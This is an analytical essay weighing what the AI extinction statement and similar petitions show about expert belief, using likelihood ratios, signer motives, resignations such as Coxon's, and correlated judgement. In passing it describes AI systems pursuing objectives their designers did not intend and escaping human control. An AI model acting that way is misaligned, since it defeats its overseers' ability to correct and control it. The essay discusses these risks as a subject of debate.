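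Defenders reply that many signers had no AI product to sell. Of the first 50 people on the Center for AI Safety's list, where the organisers put many of the best-known signers, 21 were at technology companies. The other 29 were mostly academics, but they also included a US congressman, a former UN disarmament official and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Some of the 29 had commercial ties, such as Hinton, who had just left Google, and Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft. Professors can also benefit from attention and research grants. Still, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Barto remain on the list even if every company employee is excluded. This reply rebuts the claim that the list as a whole was a marketing exercise, but it doesn't show that Altman was sincere.

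Defenders also point out that Meta's leaders did not sign, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, noted that nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face had signed either. If frightening the public were a reliable way to sell AI, these companies would have had a reason to sign too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, told The New Yorker later that year that he had never worried about the technology.

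This is a fair argument against the claim that companies signed for publicity, but a weak one against the claim that they signed when they stood to gain from regulation. Meta and Hugging Face distributed models that anyone could download, and a licensing system might have hurt them while protecting OpenAI. If the second claim is true, we would expect Meta not to have signed.

The third reply is that warning people about your own product is bad for business. In October 2026 Anthropic listed the risks to investors in its S-1, the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also listed Amodei's reputation as a risk. Such warnings are unlikely to help sell shares. But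 lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, because shareholders can sue over one that the company left out, so the wording reflects legal caution as much as the company's beliefs.

Fear of AI can lead to laws that the companies don't want. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. In May 2023 such laws were a more remote prospect, and executives could more easily have expected the statement to lead to rules they could accept.

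Altman's earlier writing is better evidence than any of this. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At the time he had no chatbot to advertise or competitors that regulation could hold back. He may already have been thinking about raising money for a laboratory, but the remark makes it hard to believe that he invented the worry in 2023 to sell ChatGPT.

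The charge that the executives signed for publicity doesn't show that they were lying, since they could have welcomed it and also been worried. But it does show that they might well have signed without believing the sentence, which makes their signatures weaker evidence of belief, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1. The executives were a small part of the list but a large part of the news coverage, so the charge weakens headlines about "industry leaders" more than it weakens the claim that some leading scientists were worried.

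### Was signing really cheap in 2023?

Some defenders would dispute that signing was easy. The organisers said in their preamble that people found it difficult to voice these concerns, and Hendrycks spoke of a "coming-out". CIO Dive contrasted that difficulty with the mood in business, where companies were rushing to adopt AI and share prices rose on announcements about it. A researcher who brought up extinction at that time risked looking like a crank. If the organisers were right, *k* was above zero and the early signatures were stronger evidence of belief than signatures on an ordinary petition.

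The objection has some force, especially for Hinton, who gave up his job at Google to speak freely and saw the text before there was a list of signers. But the organisers had an interest in presenting the signers as brave, and the personal risk they described varied. It was probably high for a young researcher in a sceptical department and low for a philosopher who had been writing about human extinction for years. Even for the young researcher, signing alongside two Turing Award winners was much safer than raising the subject alone.

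By trying to create common knowledge, the organisers were trying to make signing easier. If they succeeded, each new signature made the next one easier to give and therefore less informative.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the costs for that person. Someone with a threshold of zero is willing to sign a statement first, while someone with a threshold of 200 waits until 200 others have signed.

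Suppose signing has an extra cost of 2 at first, and every 100 names reduce that cost by 1 for everyone not yet asked. Signatures from the first people asked have a ratio of 4. After 200 names the ratio is 2, and after 500 it is 1.5, because by then 60 per cent of doubters would sign. The ratio falls even if nobody treats the earlier signatures as evidence that the statement is true.

Refusals become more informative as more people sign, while new signatures become less informative. With the same numbers, the ratio for a refusal falls from 0.67 at the start to 0.25 after 500 names, because a person who turns down an easy and popular request probably disagrees with it. The names added late are therefore the least informative on the list, and the more informative refusals from that period are not recorded.

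The Center's list doesn't show when each person signed, but the number of AI scientists on it roughly doubled between the day after its release and October 2024. So about half of them signed after newspapers around the world had reported the most famous names. These later signers probably risked less by signing than the first ones did.

### A resignation for comparison

People give up much more by resigning than by signing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of believers at AI companies would resign over the risk of extinction, and that 0.05 per cent of doubters would resign and give the same reason, perhaps because they were leaving anyway and wanted attention. A resignation for that stated reason has a likelihood ratio of 2 / 0.05, or 40. A reader who started at 50 per cent should become about 98 per cent sure that the person believes in the danger. Staying in the job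 has a ratio of about 0.98, so it is almost no evidence of doubt.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to superintelligence. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. According to the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he had been at the lab for three years, in which case leaving when he did would have cost him much less, but Coxon himself gave the four-month figure.

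He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That answers the charge of seeking publicity for Anthropic, but he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Anyone who thinks talk of extinction makes AI companies more valuable could argue that he stood to profit from those shares.

His post also had more than 115 million views by the time Axios spoke to him, but he could hardly have counted on that. Lichtenberg reports that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and that Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. A researcher deciding whether to resign would have known that they would lose money, but not how much attention they would get. The financial loss also varies between resignations. Axios noted that other researchers had resigned over safety after years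 of work, presumably once their shares had vested.

One resignation is good evidence only about the person who resigned, since on the invented numbers a company with 5,000 doubters and no believers would still produce two or three resignations of this kind. Coxon's claims about his colleagues therefore needed support from them, and some gave it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet for the problem. Hubinger kept his job, so he gave up less than Coxon did, but publicly admitting that your employer has no plan is riskier than signing a sentence that your chief executive has also signed.

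*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher outside the companies, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He and Hubinger both spoke after Coxon, when speaking up had become easier.

A large personal sacrifice shows that people mean what they say, but they can still be wrong. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement, in which an AI keeps making itself more capable at an accelerating pace. It didn't happen in that time.

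A researcher's sincere belief in the danger may be only weak evidence that the danger is real. Suppose that 50 per cent of AI researchers would believe in the danger if it were real, and 40 per cent would believe in it even if it were not. On the earlier figures for who signs and who resigns, a signature from a randomly chosen researcher would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.07 in favour of the danger being real. A resignation, despite the sacrifice involved, would have a ratio of 1.23. However much a researcher gave up, the ratio could never exceed 50 / 40, or 1.25, which is the ratio if we knew for certain that the researcher believed in the danger.

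## What the sentence says and how its signers read it

A sincere signature shows that someone agreed with a text as they understood it. To learn what the signers of the extinction statement believed, a reader has to know how much the sentence commits them to and whether they focused on the same words as the headline writers.

### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Mitigating" a risk means reducing it. Someone can want that without wanting anyone to stop building AI. The word also implies that people can reduce the risk, so someone who thought nothing would help had no reason to sign.

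The phrase "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that the risk exists but gives no probability, date or mechanism. A signer could put the chance at one in a thousand or four in five, and could picture a superintelligent system escaping human control within five years or terrorists using AI to design a virus a century from now. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety specified "advanced, future AI systems", but those words aren't in the sentence people signed.

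The phrase "should be a global priority" doesn't specify a budget, law or institution. It also uses "a" rather than "the", and governments have many priorities, some of which get very little money.

"Alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" is the hardest part to interpret. "Alongside" may mean only that AI belongs on the same list as these risks, or it may mean that AI ranks equally with them, as Roose took it when he wrote "on a par with". The comparison is also uneven, because Covid-19 killed millions of people without threatening the species. A reader who focuses on "pandemics" will therefore imagine a much smaller disaster than one who focuses on "extinction".

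### Three ways to read it

| Reading | What the sentence then means | What a person must believe to accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Extinction from AI is a real enough possibility that countries should work on preventing it | The chance isn't negligible, and some affordable measure would lower it |
| Middle | Countries should put about as much effort into it as into preventing pandemics or nuclear war | The expected harm, and the chance of reducing it, are roughly comparable |
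| Strong | Preventing it should come before almost everything else | The chance is large, or extinction is so much worse than other disasters that a small chance outweighs them |

Even the middle reading doesn't require anyone to think extinction likely. Suppose someone expects pandemics to kill 40 million people this century. The world has about 8 billion people, so a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction would mean the same expected number of deaths:

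0.005 × 8 billion = 40 million

This person could want equal effort on both and still be 99.5 per cent confident that AI will not wipe anyone out. Someone who also cares about the people who would never be born could accept the strong reading at a far lower probability. Readers therefore can't infer a signer's probability from the word "priority" without knowing something about the signer's ethics.

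People close to the statement have read it differently. In the press release, Hendrycks recalled the cooperation that had reduced the risk of nuclear war and called for "the same level of effort" on AI, which is the middle reading. Krueger, who had suggested using a single sentence, has since expressed the strong reading in the title of Krueger (2026), *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, which replaces "a global priority" with "an overriding priority". In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a signer later described the sentence as a statement of principles and denied that it called for a pause or any particular law. The signer complained that people wrongly assume anyone worried about AI must have wanted a pause.

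### Schneier signed, Ng did not

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a blog post published two days after the statement's release, Schneier wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered worth taking seriously but not panicking over. He had understood the statement to mean the same, so the headlines surprised him.

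When he agreed to sign, he was thinking of a talk he had recently given about human power outgrowing the systems that govern it. He reasoned that AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons belonged "in the same bucket", and that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. He had already expressed doubts in a 2018 book, where he wrote that fear of AI was more a reflection of society than a sign of things to come.

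In *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter to his newsletter's readers, Andrew Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. Schneier shared this doubt, and it was Ng's reason for rejecting the sentence. Ng accepted that AI could produce biased or inaccurate results, displace workers and concentrate power, but he thought its overall effect was hugely positive. He respected Hinton and Bengio enough to seek out people who could explain their fear to him.

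Two well-known technologists doubted that AI could cause extinction, and one of them signed. In the model of signing from the previous section, 60 per cent of believers and 30 per cent of doubters sign, which gives a signature a likelihood ratio of 2. If another 10 per cent of doubters sign because they read the sentence as Schneier did, the ratio falls to 60 / 40, or 1.5. Nobody knows what share of doubters actually signed for this reason. Schneier could correct the record on his popular blog, but a less prominent signer who made the same mistake may have left no trace of it.

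Other critics focused on AI's other harms rather than on the probability of extinction. Fortune quoted the computational linguist Emily Bender, who wanted people to worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI. Fortune's columnist David Meyer was sceptical about extinction but thought that AI could be a "societal-scale" risk without it. Social media had weakened social bonds and damaged young people's mental health, and he feared that AI would do something similar. Someone with these priorities could think extinction possible and still refuse to sign.

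Schneier also endorsed a claim by the commentators Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that most signers expected runaway AI to be some way off and to depend on a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. This may have been true of many signers, but the passage Schneier quotes includes no count. One signer, Sutskever, wrote in 2023 that superintelligence seemed far off but could arrive within the decade.

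### From 5 per cent to more than 80 per cent

Some signers have given their own estimates of the danger. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects several of these estimates on a page called *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. Everyone in this table signed the extinction statement.

| Signer | Year | Estimate | What the estimate refers to |
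|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | Above 80% | "Doom" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | 2023 | 70% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | Above 50% | The "existential threat" |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2024 | 50% | AI wiping out humanity, with no time limit |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | 2023 | Between 10% and 90% | "Doom" |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 20% | Most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI |
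| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | About 20% | AI turning out catastrophic |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | About 20% | Her own death from AI before 2100 |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |

The people in the table were answering different questions, which accounts for some of the spread. Christiano put the chance that most humans would die at 20 per cent, but the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future at 46 per cent. His figures apply only if someone builds powerful AI, while Krakovna's covers the period before 2100 and allows for the possibility that nobody builds it. Legg added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

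There is also real disagreement about the size of the risk. Kokotajlo called people who put it below about 20 per cent "very unreasonable", which would include Schneier and, when he is less worried, Legg. Hendrycks could have signed the same sentence when his estimate was about 20 per cent or two years later, when it had passed 80 per cent, a change of roughly sixteenfold or more in the odds.

The estimates from these nine people can't be used to work out the average for everyone who signed. Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so they had good reason to choose signers who were worried. People who can give a number have probably also thought about the danger more than most. The table is good evidence that the signers' estimates ranged widely, but it doesn't reliably show what a typical signer's estimate was.

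The website expresses its own reservations about such numbers. Two people might both put the chance of disaster at 70 per cent, one because they think nothing can prevent it and the other because they think people could prevent it but won't. Only the second would see much point in a statement about mitigation.

Some signers explained why they signed without estimating how likely the risk was. Meyer asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben why he had signed, given that the statement might draw attention away from the climate. McKibben replied that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. That is a reason to heed warnings early, and a person could accept it while assigning almost any probability to the risk.

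### What the pause letter's signers had in mind

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the fullest account of why people sign AI statements. It covers early signers of the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then nearly every other early signatory with a connection to MIT, who they expected would be more likely to answer an email from an MIT address. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. People without time for an interview could fill in one of two online forms.

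Hardly any of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe any signer expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read it all. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about.

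The signers all agreed that AI development was moving too fast, and many signed in the hope that a famous letter would make politicians and the public pay attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

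Many of their worries were about the present or the near future. Most interviewees mentioned job losses. Others spoke of

- convincing falsehoods and political manipulation;
- people growing attached to chatbots;
- phishing, and fake kidnappings that use a cloned voice;
- military uses of AI;
- the treatment of poorly paid workers who label data and moderate content;
- a few companies becoming more powerful than most countries.

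Very few mentioned the environment. Struckman and Kupiec attributed nearly all of these fears to companies releasing systems whose inner workings nobody understood.

A minority did agree with the letter as written. Reiner thought a pause would be wise. James Koppel, a software researcher whose main worry was existential risk, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

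Andrew Barto signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. In his interview he explained that an AI system may pursue the objective it was given instead of what its designers wanted, which is a standard step in arguments for extinction risk. He also talked about propaganda and unreliable news, and said engineers would never let the public test a new kind of bridge by driving over it. A reader couldn't tell from either signature which of these concerns mattered most to him.

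The study has serious limits, and Struckman and Kupiec admitted to "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". Everyone they wrote to had signed, about three-quarters never replied, and MIT was overrepresented. One of the 27 contributors they thanked by name, a former Microsoft executive, had not signed the letter. They often wrote "many" or "several" instead of giving numbers. Most of the interviews took place about a month after the letter appeared, when the companies plainly weren't pausing, and that may have made it easier for people to say they had never expected a pause.

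Even so, the replies show that not all signers believed the whole letter. If the "large majority" who foresaw no apocalypse was 30 of the 37 people who replied, they would make up about a fifth of everyone contacted, even if all 106 people who didn't reply had foreseen one.

The result probably overstates the problem for the extinction statement. The pause letter made many claims over several paragraphs, and signers weighed them up. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told the students that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that "on average" its sentiment matched his own. The extinction statement is a single sentence, so a signer can't agree with it on average in the same way. Schneier signed it while rejecting its premise, but he had to overlook a word to do so.

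### Why texts that more people can sign reveal less

Organisers want many signatures, and the surest way to get them is to leave out whatever people might object to. Hendrycks told Fortune that "people might object to small details" in a longer statement. He hoped the published statement would inspire further thought about policies.

An example with invented numbers shows the price of this. Imagine 1,000 researchers with the following estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction:

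- 200 put it at practically zero;
- 300 put it at 1 per cent;
- 300 put it at 5 per cent;
- 150 put it at 20 per cent;
- 50 put it above 50 per cent.

The 800 people who put the chance at 1 per cent or higher might all accept a text saying that the risk deserves attention. A quarter of them put the chance at 20 per cent or higher, compared with a fifth of the whole group, so a reader learns little about someone's estimate from their accepting the text. If the text instead said that the chance was at least 5 per cent, 500 people could accept it, and 40 per cent of them would be at 20 per cent or higher. If it said at least 20 per cent, only 200 could accept it, but a reader would know that all of them were seriously alarmed.

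Readers don't always learn more about signers' views from a longer statement. In principle, every added claim gives people another reason not to sign. The pause letter's signers didn't treat it that way. Each skipped different lines of the long text, which made their signatures hard to interpret. With the extinction statement, readers at least know which proposition the signers were considering.

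*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), by the philosopher and historian of science John Beatty, examines a 1950s panel of geneticists that faced a similar choice when it had to settle on a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The panel had to weigh the benefits of consensus against those of accurately reporting how far its members disagreed, and concerns about credibility and authority shaped the result. Experts in this position may "jointly accept" a view, publicly endorsing it as the group's position while their private opinions differ.

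The blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement* quotes Beatty on why experts might hide their disagreements. They may think the public is better off hearing one voice, as children supposedly are when their parents hide disagreements about how to raise them. They may also want to protect their standing as experts. That second motive could easily apply to AI. If the Center had printed a probability next to each name, the list would have run from practically zero to more than 80 per cent, and newspapers might have reported that the experts had no idea.

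The comparison is imperfect because the geneticists were a committee that had to agree on a number, while most of the AI signers never deliberated together and received a finished text. The Center was also open about its method, since Hendrycks said he wanted to unite people who disagreed. Still, the effect on a reader who sees only the list of signers is much the same.

### A coalition that disagrees about extinction

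In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading and drew signers from opposite sides of the extinction debate. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It says Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". Frank (2026) reported in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, that about 430 people had signed by the evening after its release.

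The signers include Soares, whose book title says that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who dismissed fears of an AI takeover in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. They also include campaigners for a pause and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company convinced that its own dominance serves the greater good.

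People can sign the statement without believing that AI might escape human control, because the text opens by reporting that Anthropic warns of this. Signers who believe the warning can accuse the company of recklessness, and those who think it exaggerated can accuse the company of using fear to gain power. A signature is therefore decent evidence that someone is hostile to Anthropic, but almost no evidence of what they think about the risk of extinction.

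This text is roughly three times as long as the extinction statement and far more specific, yet its signers held a wider range of views on extinction. A detailed statement can still attract both sides of a dispute if it leaves out the question they disagree about.

Hendrycks, McKibben, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, signed the extinction statement in 2023, as did Amodei. In 2026 the four signed a text condemning the company he runs. They could sign both without changing their minds, because the 2023 statement did not address who should build powerful AI, or whether anyone should.

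### The agreement that remains

Defenders can answer that people don't need the same reasons or numbers to agree. Two householders may put the yearly chance of a fire at 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent and both want a smoke alarm. On this view, a shared minimum is a real agreement, and it is useful because people can act on it before they settle their other disputes. In a later comment on *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, one co-signer wrote that they still thought the sentence true and important, and that they almost always showed it with selected names in talks to officials and business leaders.

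The defence is sound but limited, because "global priority" does not name a specific measure, as "smoke alarm" does. Householders who agree only that fire safety matters might still disagree about installing sprinklers. A similar split appeared when the 2025 superintelligence statement proposed a ban. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but the company heads who had joined them in 2023 did not.

Signers who took the words literally agreed at least that extinction from AI is possible enough to take seriously, that people can make it less likely, and that countries should treat doing so as one of their important common tasks. These claims are substantive, since Ng rejected the first and Bender objected to the third. The signers did not have to agree on whether extinction is likely or close, whether AI would have to escape human control to cause it, or whether companies should slow down.

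A minimum that covers every signer has to be lower, because Schneier signed and did not think AI could cause extinction. He did agree that it belongs with pandemics and nuclear war among the dangers governments should work on.

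## How many independent expert judgements a list contains

A claim gains a lot of support if hundreds of experts reach it separately. The classic explanation is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the voters are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the majority's chance of being right then rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

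If voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three of them is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent, because in a large group it is rare for most voters to be wrong at once.

Independence matters as much for a signatory list as for a vote. With the invented numbers used earlier for the downsides of signing, a signature from a randomly chosen researcher had a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 in favour of the danger being real. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so if 350 randomly chosen researchers all signed independently, the combined ratio would be in the tens of billions, enough to convince almost any doubter. The extinction statement should persuade readers far less than that, partly because the list leaves out refusals and partly because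 AI researchers learn from one another and so can all make the same mistake.

### The effective number of opinions

A standard formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of a crowd:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here *n* is the number of people and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The formula comes from averaging estimates. If the typical squared error of one person's estimate is *v*, the average of *n* independent estimates has a squared error of *v*/*n*. If the errors are correlated, the squared error is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate.

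For 350 signers and a correlation of 0.1, this gives

350 / (1 + 349 × 0.1) ≈ 10

| Average correlation | 35 signers | 350 signers | 31,810 signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 350 | 31,810 |
| 0.01 | 26 | 78 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last column uses the number of people who signed the pause letter, 31,810. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, however many people sign. At a correlation of 0.1 that limit is 10, and 31,810 signatures contain hardly more independent judgements than 350 signatures would.

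Even an average correlation of 0.1 can greatly reduce the number of independent judgements in a long list. If ten laboratories each have 35 signers who all copy their laboratory's director, and the ten directors think independently, the list of 350 names contains only ten independent opinions. The average correlation between signers is still just under 0.1, because most pairs work in different laboratories and their opinions are unrelated.

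With ten independent signatures instead of 350, the combined likelihood ratio falls from tens of billions to about 2. This result is approximate because the formula is for averaging numerical estimates, whereas a signature only records agreement. Nobody has measured *r* for the signers of the extinction statement, so their effective number could be 78 or three.

Agreement alone doesn't show that *r* is high. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines two students who each answer five out of six logic questions correctly. Because both are usually right, they must give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time. The worrying kind of correlation is a tendency to agree even when the answer is wrong.

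### Why the signers might be wrong together

People can make the same errors without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a secret ballot doesn't guarantee that votes are independent, since voters may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. The signers of the extinction statement also had a lot in common, so their judgements may not have been independent.

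Some signatories had taught others. Hinton supervised Ilya Sutskever's doctorate and Bengio supervised Ian Goodfellow's. Barto supervised Richard Sutton, who didn't sign but later supervised David Silver, who did. Many had also worked for the same companies. Among the first 50 names on the Center for AI Safety's list, seven gave Google or Google DeepMind as their employer and five gave OpenAI. At least seven more had worked for one of these companies earlier, including Hinton, Norvig, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. Some also shared a funder, Open Philanthropy, which had supported Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for AI Safety itself, and OpenAI in its early years.

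Shared arguments may matter more than any of these ties. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody can misapply. Even if they all discovered the method separately, their unanimous verdict is only 90 per cent reliable, because they all misjudge a chicken with a misleading strut. Many people who worry about extinction rely on the argument that an AI could adopt a harmful subgoal while pursuing a harmless goal. Researchers on different continents may each have thought this argument through carefully, but if it has a flaw that is hard to spot, most of them will have missed it.

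Shared evidence limits how accurate a crowd can be. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the shared evidence is sound, and each person is right 70 per cent of the time if it is sound and 30 per cent of the time if it is misleading. One person is then right 62 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 people about 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 80 per cent. Adding a million more people doesn't help, because a huge crowd is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem along these lines, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

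Even that limited advantage isn't guaranteed. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, a paper on whether philosophers should trust the majority in their field, discusses how dependence can make a group less competent than its members. For example, a group's shared evidence might have a 60 per cent chance of being sound, and each member might be right 80 per cent of the time if it is and 45 per cent if it isn't. Each member is then right 66 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of a very large group is right only 60 per cent of the time.

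Later signers could also see who had signed before them. Famous names made it easier to sign and may have made the statement more believable. Suppose each person has a private hint about the danger that is right 70 per cent of the time, and people decide in turn, each seeing what the others did. The first two have hints that the danger is real, so they sign. A third person whose own hint points the other way has two hints in favour and one against, so it is reasonable to sign as well. Everyone after that is in the same position and signs regardless of their own hint.

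Economists call this an information cascade. The list contains two judgements whether it has three names or 300, and its likelihood ratio stays at (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4. Someone considering whether to sign the extinction statement had even less information than the people in this example, who can see refusals.

The signers' opinions were at least partly independent, though. LeCun worked under Hinton as a young researcher and helped to invent the same technology, but reached the opposite conclusion, so a shared background doesn't determine an opinion. The signers' reasons and estimates also vary widely, which suggests that they didn't all get their opinion from one source.

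### Does a student who follows a supervisor add anything?

A doctoral student might sign a statement the day after her supervisor does. Philosophers disagree about whether the signature of a follower like her adds any evidence.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs, even though they are exactly as reliable as he is. Goldman shows this with likelihood ratios. The ratio for the guru and a follower together is the ratio for the guru alone, multiplied by

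P(follower agrees, if the guru believes it and it is true) / P(follower agrees, if the guru believes it and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the second opinion changes nothing. The same is true of someone who follows the guru 80 per cent of the time, if that rate is the same when the guru is right as when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

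A follower's agreement still adds weight if the follower listens to the leader's reasons, looks for objections and would sometimes catch a mistake. Goldman thought that an outsider could often presume this much independence among scientists, because they criticise each other's work.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady (2007) objects even to the narrow claim. He argues that Goldman's proof makes an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger group of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists, so their trust in her is a reason to believe her. Coady calls this ability to identify experts meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to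 Believe Now*, found the point persuasive for climate science, because even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for a conclusion, they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, argues that people who follow a source add evidence if they assess it first, but not if they merely parrot it. Barnett illustrates her argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked Beth's working first, his agreement is some evidence that she made no mistake. If he checked only that she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is reliable.

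Barnett accepts much of this but thinks the value of a second opinion depends on whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. If we know before the exam that Chad trusts Beth and will copy her, we have already learned whatever we can about her from his trust, and we learn nothing more by seeing him write down her answer.

Barnett also shows that being able to disagree isn't enough to make a judgement independent. In one of his cases, Chad rolls a die before each question. If he gets a six, he writes the opposite of Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies it. He could easily have disagreed with her, but when he agrees, we learn only that he didn't roll a six.

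The student's signature can be judged in the same way. Here are three versions of her, with invented figures:

- She signs whatever her supervisor signs. The ratio for her signature is 1 / 1, so it adds nothing.
- She reads the arguments herself. She would sign 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent if it weren't. The ratio is 1.5.
- She would refuse one time in five because she dislikes publicity. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.8, which is 1 again.

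Coady and Lackey are right that her signature may add weight, and Goldman's formula allows for it. It adds weight if she would have been more likely to refuse to sign if the danger were not real. Her judgement of her supervisor might add a little too, but she probably chose him for his skill at AI research, which is a better reason to trust his code than his opinion about the end of civilisation. If he is Hinton, her regard for him adds little, because everybody already knows how highly other researchers regard him.

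A reader of the list can't tell which kind of student signed, so the predictability of a signature is a better guide to how much it should count. By Barnett's standard, the signature of the one research scientist from Meta counts for more than another from a former student of Hinton's, because fewer people would have predicted it.

### Do readers notice when agreement has one source?

A list of names does less harm if readers give it less weight because of this kind of dependence. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people do this in *The Illusion of Consensus*. In their first experiment, 240 American adults read made-up news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic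 and one pessimistic article. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

Citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The two-point gap was small enough to be chance. Most people had noticed the repetition, since they did well when the researchers asked them to pick out the experts' names.

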